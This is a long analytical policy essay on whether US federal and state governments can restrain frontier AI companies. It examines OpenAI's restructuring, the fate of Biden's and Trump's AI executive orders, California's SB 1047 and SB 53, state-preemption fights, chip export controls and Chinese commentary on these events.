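Two state governments did act when OpenAI tried to change its structure. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. In OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the board said that investors "need conventional equity" at this scale. So far, this fits the view that capital drives American AI.

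OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and bankers to examine the deal. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

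The two states allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is barred from sitting on the corporation's board.

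Bonta's terms are in a memorandum that he and OpenAI signed (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI's nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and senior members of the for-profit corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter. These promises are stronger than a voluntary commitment because a San Francisco court settles disputes and neither party can end the agreement alone.

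Investors still got most of what they wanted. OpenAI dropped its capped-profit structure, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 per cent stake, valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The foundation could receive more shares if the company's value rises enough. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

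Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its only serious attempt seems to have been in November 2023, and it failed. The nonprofit and the corporation may also have largely the same directors, since the states required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the corporation's board and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

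On balance, the restructuring counts against the claim that American AI is beyond state control. Two state attorneys general used ordinary charity law to make a leading lab abandon a central part of its plan and accept continuing supervision. But they had this power because OpenAI began as a charity, and they would not have it over a lab that began as an ordinary company. The federal government has no role in either state's terms, so the terms are little evidence of what Washington can do. No Chinese comment on the attorneys general's conditions has turned up, including from people who saw the 2023 crisis as a victory for capital.

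The conditions also do not address the pressure that forced the board to back down in 2023. If the safety committee halted a valuable model, the staff could still threaten to leave, and a rich company could offer to hire them.

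## What does the revocation of Biden's AI order show about presidential promises?

No federal agency took part in OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, but the White House had been collecting promises from the frontier labs since that summer. On 30 October, eighteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, President Biden signed an executive order that made some of those promises legally binding.

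### From promise to duty

Seven companies made the first promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. None promised to slow development or to stop at a given level of capability. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. The administration called the commitments an "important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence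 Companies* (2023).

Biden acted in October by issuing Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious security risk, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. Each company had to report what it was training or planned to train, who held the weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

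Until Commerce set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who owned or was building a computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report that too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Training would take longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

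Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. This gave the order legal force that the voluntary commitments lacked. But companies only had to report, and the provision did not let Commerce stop a training run or block a release.

### What lapsed and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions, between an order on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, borders and climate policy, not AI.

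He did so three days later, in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. Trump gave the review to three officials, including his special adviser for AI and crypto, the venture capitalist David Sacks. They also had 180 days to produce an action plan.

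The order's reporting requirement ended immediately. It had still been in force that Monday, according to the Associated Press story *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* in The Philadelphia Inquirer, but the reports were confidential and little is known about how the system worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much it had improved safety.

Other parts of Biden's policy survived. Agencies had already written the studies he asked for, and the AI Safety Institute kept working. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was still testing models before release under voluntary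 agreements in June 2026. The compulsory part of Biden's system ended with his presidency, but the voluntary part continued, probably because companies that can withdraw from testing have less reason to lobby against it.

Trump also went back on his own assurance about one of Biden's orders. On his second day in office he said he would keep a recent Biden order on building AI data centres, but he revoked it on 23 July 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

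### Xiao Qian on the Action Plan

That same day the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", and three executive orders on federal procurement, infrastructure and technology exports. Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian analysed the package in *Behind America's New AI Policy* that September.

Xiao starts with deregulation. She describes Executive Order 14179 as an attempt to remove Biden-era constraints. She calls the plan "more assertive and coercive" because it would steer federal money away from states with restrictive AI laws. She calls the underlying idea "permissionless innovation", which puts technological progress ahead of precautionary oversight. She says the rest of the plan promotes data centres, domestic chipmaking, and the use of AI across industry and by the armed forces.

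Much of this describes a government directing companies. Xiao writes of a 100 per cent tariff on imported chips, meant to force production back to America, and of technology giants moving investment home "under mounting government pressure". She even presents Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, as the administration's own programme, though the Associated Press described it as a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

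Xiao turns to the companies' influence at the end. She argues that the "tech right", conservative entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley, heavily influenced the policy. Her evidence is mainly about personnel. Sacks played a central part in drafting the AI orders and the plan, Dario Gil moved from IBM to the Department of Energy, and Elon Musk advised Trump informally. (She also calls Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, the chief executive of Scale AI, but the Associated Press gave that title to Alexandr Wang.)

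Xiao therefore attributes the turn to deregulation to a political movement with a market ideology, which is close to blaming capital. She attributes the goal of global leadership, which she says Biden shared, to rivalry, and gives party politics little attention. She doesn't argue that companies asked for the revocation, or that Washington couldn't control them if it tried. She describes the result as a "deeper integration of national policy and industry interests", which could mean either that companies have captured the government or that the two are pursuing a joint strategy.

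Xiao wrote eight months after the revocation. Chinese commentators probably also discussed it in January 2025, but a partial search did not find any examples.

### The order Trump called off

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. White House officials then drafted an order inviting companies to give federal agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that he called off the ceremony that day, while some invited executives were already travelling to Washington, because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

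Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning, according to the Politico report cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Officials had briefed him on the draft and believed he could accept it. According to Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice and slow releases. He also worried that a later administration could easily make the testing compulsory.

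The roles of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, are less clear. The Washington Post and Semafor, both relying on unnamed people, reported that the two had helped persuade the White House to change its plans. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk called this false and said he still didn't know what was in the order, while Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. Summaries of the Post's story also disagree about when the calls took place. The Decoder places them between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning, but the Greek news site Enikos places Musk's and Zuckerberg's on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters of his decision.

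OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government most wanted to test, supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Many of Trump's voters wanted more regulation than he was offering. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security.

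### An invitation to be tested

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The main change cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. South Korea's Segye Ilbo reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attended a White House meeting the day before the signing, and that Sacks had joined by telephone and accepted the compromise.

Almost every duty in the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) falls on the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other agencies must strengthen federal networks and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order lets AI companies take part in the testing but doesn't require them to.

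| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks of a lab | Reports on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model for government testers |
| Which models | Initially, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the NSA designates for their cyber capabilities |
| When | On an ongoing basis | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
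| Must the lab comply? | Yes | No |
| New power to block a release | None in the reporting provision | None |

The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. This leaves intact any power that agencies already have under other laws, so the order is narrower than the ban on licensing that Defense One (2026) reported. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one such power, export control, against Anthropic.

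American experts disagreed about how much the order changed. Saif Khan, who had advised Biden on technology, said that it set up voluntary testing of the kind Biden's administration was already doing, according to The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the new mechanisms more significant, especially the NSA's classified benchmarks. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues), Tess deBlanc-Knowles pointed out that clear federal expectations would save the labs from inventing their own procedures, as Anthropic had had to do for Mythos. A lab's support for testing is therefore weak evidence that it was sacrificing its own interests.

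### Chinese comment on the 2026 orders

One of the more substantial Chinese accounts is Cheng Cheng (程程) (2026), *软干预？特朗普这项AI模型审查行政令背后藏着哪些信号* ("Soft intervention?"), published by the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). In it, the Shanghai lawyer Xiang Chen (项晨) says that Washington still puts development first and regulates weakly. He calls Trump's executive order on AI model review a "soft intervention" (软干预) in response to the risks that Mythos revealed. The order imposes no legal duties or penalties on companies, but he thinks they may cooperate anyway to avoid unwelcome attention, which he calls "soft compulsion" (软强制).

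Xiang also notes that the order came at a convenient moment for investors. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. A voluntary system with no licences gave both companies a clearer regulatory outlook. Xiang does not say that they obtained the order for this reason, although Cheng cites a Xinhua report that industry lobbying had shortened the testing period. Party politics and rivalry with China play little part in Xiang's explanation.

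Gao (2026), in *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* ("From laissez-faire to prior review"), argues that American AI policy made a U-turn because of a struggle inside the White House. Hegseth's camp feared that foreign adversaries could turn frontier models into weapons, Sacks wanted to let companies race ahead, and Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted a voluntary compromise. Company bosses telephoned Trump in May, but in Gao's account they were one influence among several and didn't get everything they wanted.

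Gao makes two mistakes about the orders. The article dates the revocation to Trump's third day in office, probably by confusing it with Executive Order 14179, and at one point says that the June order "required" (要求) companies to give the government 30 days. The second mistake overstates the power the order gave Washington. A Chinese reader could get a similar impression from Xu Luyi's (徐路易) headline in Caixin, which called the June order a "regulatory order" (监管行政令). China Military Online, in an article that People's Daily Online reposted, introduced the order as a measure to strengthen cyber-defence and illustrated it with American military drones. That framing suggests more interest in military rivalry than in capital.

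### Who undid the promise?

In May 2024, Patrick Zhang reported that Chinese experts doubted presidential promises would last, and the record strongly supports their doubt. A new president ended the only binding federal duty on frontier labs in an afternoon. He could have done so even if every American AI company had wanted to keep the order. Sacks had a similar doubt, fearing what a later president might do with Trump's testing system.

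Some evidence connects the revocation to capital. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump and sat on Meta's board, had argued that government scrutiny of AI would "hamstring" America while China advanced. Trump's platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. After taking office, Trump made Sacks, another venture capitalist, one of the officials who would decide which of Biden's other AI measures to undo.

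Party politics explains the revocation at least as well. The same platform complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas" in Biden's order, and Trump revoked it together with 77 other actions, most of them unrelated to technology. The Washington Times (2025) reported praise for the decision from within the industry, but also from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, which thought Biden had stretched presidential emergency powers. Wang of Scale AI, who was in Washington for the inauguration, declined to name anything harmful in the order and said he strongly agreed with parts of it. Trump would probably have revoked the order without any lobbying, although investors may have helped put the promise into his platform.

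The cancelled signing in May 2026 is better evidence of company influence. A well-connected investor objected, and Trump dropped a finished draft within hours. But the delay lasted only twelve days, and two leading labs had supported the order. The episode fits the view that companies have captured the government better than the view that the government is too weak to control them, since nobody doubted that Trump could sign the order. But it also suggests that rival business interests and Trump's own security officials were competing to influence him.

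Sacks and Trump both used rivalry with China as their argument, so it is hard to separate from either explanation. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, observes that opponents of regulation constantly appeal to this rivalry, and answers that China largely caught up with America while imposing much heavier rules on its own companies. A Chinese analyst might reasonably conclude that the rivalry is a pretext, but Trump may also believe the argument.

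## What do the SB 1047 veto and the preemption fights show about state law?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order with a signature, but no president can repeal a California statute. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated frontier labs more strictly than Biden's order had. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His veto fits the view that capital prevails over the state, but that view fits less well with later events, since several states passed AI laws and Congress refused to block them.

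### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Biden's order used the same number of operations but had no cost condition. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to train a covered model further would also have had a developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

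The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale by a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

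A developer had duties at each stage:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut everything down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- After release, it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and send him a signed statement of compliance every year. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor annually.

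SB 1047's strictest clause would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an official's approval before release, and the attorney general could have sued any developer he thought had broken the law.

If a violation of SB 1047 caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limit rose to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or an injunction, so a judge could have ordered a lab to withdraw a model. Biden's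 reporting rule did not give federal agencies such powers.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Bustamante (2024) gives both counts in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, and the dates match those on the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9 for the Assembly, possibly from a count taken before every member had voted.

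### The lobbying and the veto

Because there was no federal law, SB 1047 would in practice have set a national standard. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry to defeat it. Newsom said that the bill "had created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM.

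People with less money at stake also opposed SB 1047. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Mozilla, which develops open-source software, and eight California Democrats in Congress among the opponents. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit". Her group argued that it relied on unfinished technical standards.

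On the other side, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* listed scientists, AI workers, actors and unions among those who urged Newsom to sign. Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, also supported the bill. Anthropic told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By then, Bustamante reports, Wiener had taken industry advice and dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, concluded that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community. "Capital" was on both sides, though most of it was against the bill.

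Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that the public might therefore feel safer than it was. He also said that the bill took no account of how a system was used, and would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

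These reasons are respectable, but they conflict. A governor who worried mainly about small models would want a broader law, yet Newsom also feared "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might even have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. A governor has reasons to keep such an industry happy, including jobs and tax revenue, whether or not anyone lobbies him.

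CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, along with the opposition from Congress, as key factors in Newsom's veto. Nobody outside the governor's office knows how much each mattered. The veto is moderately good evidence that capital has captured the government, but poor evidence that the government is weak, since Newsom could have made the bill law. The legislature could have overridden him with two-thirds of each house. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate, but was six short of the 54 needed in the Assembly.

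### American critics on a Chinese website

China Daily (2024) published an English-language report of the veto on one of its regional sites. It quotes Teri Olle, director of the campaign group Economic Security California Action, who said that the bill's failure demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep-pocketed tech industry". Wiener called the veto "a setback in oversight of massive corporations". The report also quotes the California Chamber of Commerce and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who both welcomed Newsom's decision.

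All of these people were taking part in an American debate. The report adds no Chinese analysis, so quoting Olle from it as a Chinese view would be a mistake. At most, one can infer that the editors were willing to publish her accusation alongside the replies.

Several Chinese-language searches have found no article devoted to the veto, though Chinese scholars may have discussed it in journals or in passing. It would be odd for them to ignore the veto, because it is a better example of companies defeating regulation than the OpenAI crisis, in which no government took part. One possible reason for the lack of articles is that Chinese critics of American regulation focus mostly on the federal government. Qiao Xiao, for instance, complained that there was no unified federal system.

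### The weaker laws that passed

Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Trump Moves to Shut Down State AI Laws Across the U.S.* (Kantra, 2026) summarizes SB 53 as requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report major incidents. It uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

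| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
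| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kantra reports that the act requires companies to assess risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois legislators borrowed from both laws for SB 315, which also deals with developers' plans for preventing catastrophes. The bill had reached Governor JB Pritzker's desk by June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

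As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify that AI models met safety standards. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over harm those models caused. Certification was optional, so that version of the bill required nothing of a lab willing to face lawsuits without that defence.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote, while industry associations opposed it. A lab could support a law because it wants regulation, or because the law requires it to change very little. The leading labs were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue and their rivals to do the same. It also left out everything in SB 1047 that could have kept a model off the market. A legislature captured by the industry might well produce such a law.

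Still, the law requires large labs to publish their frameworks and follow them, which had been voluntary. Anthropic's support for it is therefore evidence against the claim that AI companies resist all state control. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the companies decide how strict a bill can be and still become law.

A better test of industry capture would be a law that passed despite companies' opposition, such as the one Connecticut enacted in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed SB 5, a broad AI law, at a committee hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. He signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This is only limited evidence against capture, because SB 5 was not chiefly about training frontier models and CCIA does not speak for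 every lab.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

Companies can fight state AI laws one at a time, but there are many of them. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Federal preemption would override them all at once. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because AI would spread faster and produce more tax revenue. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

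In 2025 David Sacks and other officials pushed for a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation in Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost federal money for broadband. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. The defeat of the companies and investors who wanted preemption is hard to explain if capital controls Congress.

The margin exaggerates how many senators objected, though. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Some opponents thought it wrong to block state laws without a federal law to replace them. Others were right-wing populists, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who helped organize the resistance, and Senator Josh Hawley, who saw preemption as a gift to technology companies. Supporters tried again that autumn with a clause in the annual defence bill, this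 time with Trump's public backing, and failed again.

*"Loosening the reins" for AI giants!*, a Hong Kong market-news report from GMT8 Press, also describes an Oval Office meeting in November 2025. According to unnamed insiders, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned Trump that differing state laws could make America lose the AI race, and Sacks agreed. Trump immediately told his staff to deal with the matter by executive order. If the insiders are right, Huang helped get from the president what Congress had twice refused. That is good evidence of his access to Trump, but Trump had already been asking Congress for the same thing, so Huang may not have needed to persuade him much.

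### The order of December 2025

Trump signed the order on 11 December. As Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, explained, states could go on enforcing their laws until a court blocked them. The order set several things in motion:

- The attorney general was to form a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. One of its arguments would be the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states even where Congress has passed no law.
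- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that made AI models "alter their truthful outputs".
- States with onerous laws would lose some of the money left in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- Sacks and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were to propose a federal law that would override state ones, except in areas such as child safety.

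Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called the plan a hodgepodge of "faulty legal theories" in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). He pointed out that Congress had created the broadband programme, which limits how far a president can change its conditions.

Li Ruixiang's overstated account of the order and Xiao Qian's earlier remarks on the threat to restrictive states' federal money both address this conflict. Both are right that Washington was trying to weaken regulation, but they describe a federal government that puts pressure on the states, not one that companies can defy. GMT8 Press adds no Chinese argument, since the critics it quotes are American and its own comment is that the order was good news for AI shares. One Chinese-language search found no article devoted to preemption, but a single search is far too little to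 conclude that there are none.

### What the threats achieved

The pressure worked best on Republicans. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader in the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reasons, but the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Kantra cites reports that lawmakers in Florida and Ohio also had second thoughts about their AI bills.

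Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The act aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice, on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This is probably the clearest case of a company and the federal government both opposing a state law and getting a weaker one. But Polis had voiced reservations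 about the original act when he signed it, so he may not have needed much pressure to replace it.

In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its law by then. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

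Elsewhere the order had less effect. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The newspaper also wrote that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, which is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's suit over Colorado's act. No one disputes that the order had failed to stop states from legislating.

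Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced an AI task force in January, presumably the one the order called for. In October her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a broader mission, including misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals. The new task force also coordinates the Justice Department's civil lawsuits on AI, so it could still take states to court.

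State officials also have powers that do not depend on any AI statute. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts under ordinary consumer law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not. If they win, they could impose real costs on a frontier lab without federal help.

### A floor or a ceiling

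By December 2026, no court had decided whether the administration's legal theories were sound, and Congress had not passed a preemption law. The proposals in Congress had become much friendlier to the states. A House draft in June would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the ban.

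In July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. States therefore could not require more than the federal rules in those areas.

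On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling, overriding weaker ones but leaving stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not yet released a full text.

State attorneys general want to keep their powers too. In September a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to create a comprehensive federal framework without preempting state law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), their requests included mandatory safety tests and international coordination to manage the pace of AI development.

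Industry representatives still want one set of rules. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption was not an end in itself and that companies needed a "harmonized national approach" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would not provide one, because each state could still add stricter rules.

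Democrats will control both houses from January, but with 56 senators they will need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so Shen Yi was right that companies could ask Trump to veto whatever Congress passes. Such a veto would spare the labs new federal duties, but it would also leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place, with nothing in federal law to stop other states from passing something stricter.

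## Can Washington restrain its AI companies when it wants to?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but between 2022 and 2026 federal agencies used their older powers over exports, government purchasing and consumer protection on AI or chip companies. These cases help distinguish a lack of power to restrain companies from a lack of will. If a company defied an agency without consequences, that would support the view that the government is too weak to control it. If companies obeyed even when it seriously hurt their business, Washington had the power to restrain them, and its leniency elsewhere needs another explanation.

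### Chips for China

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 export controls by designing weaker chips it could still sell to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export one of these chips, the H20, to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply orders it could no longer use. The company publicly opposed the controls but obeyed them. This is strong evidence against the view that Washington is too weak to restrain its AI companies, at least for a company that needs permission to sell abroad.

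The controls are weaker evidence that the government acts independently of capital, because people backed by technology money helped bring them about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a Wired report that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. One was Tarun Chhabra, who later helped lead the American delegation in Geneva. CSET took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which had also given $30 million to OpenAI. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Some technology fortunes therefore supported the people behind a policy that cost Nvidia billions, which is evidence against treating capital as a single force.

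Trump relaxed the controls in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, a republished Bloomberg column, connects the decision to lobbying. The industry had just succeeded in removing a defence bill clause that would have made Nvidia serve American customers before foreign ones. That same week, David Sacks was defending Trump's plan to override state AI laws by arguing that the state laws would let China "race ahead". The columnist concluded that China is a "useful bogeyman" for Washington until technology companies want to sell it something.

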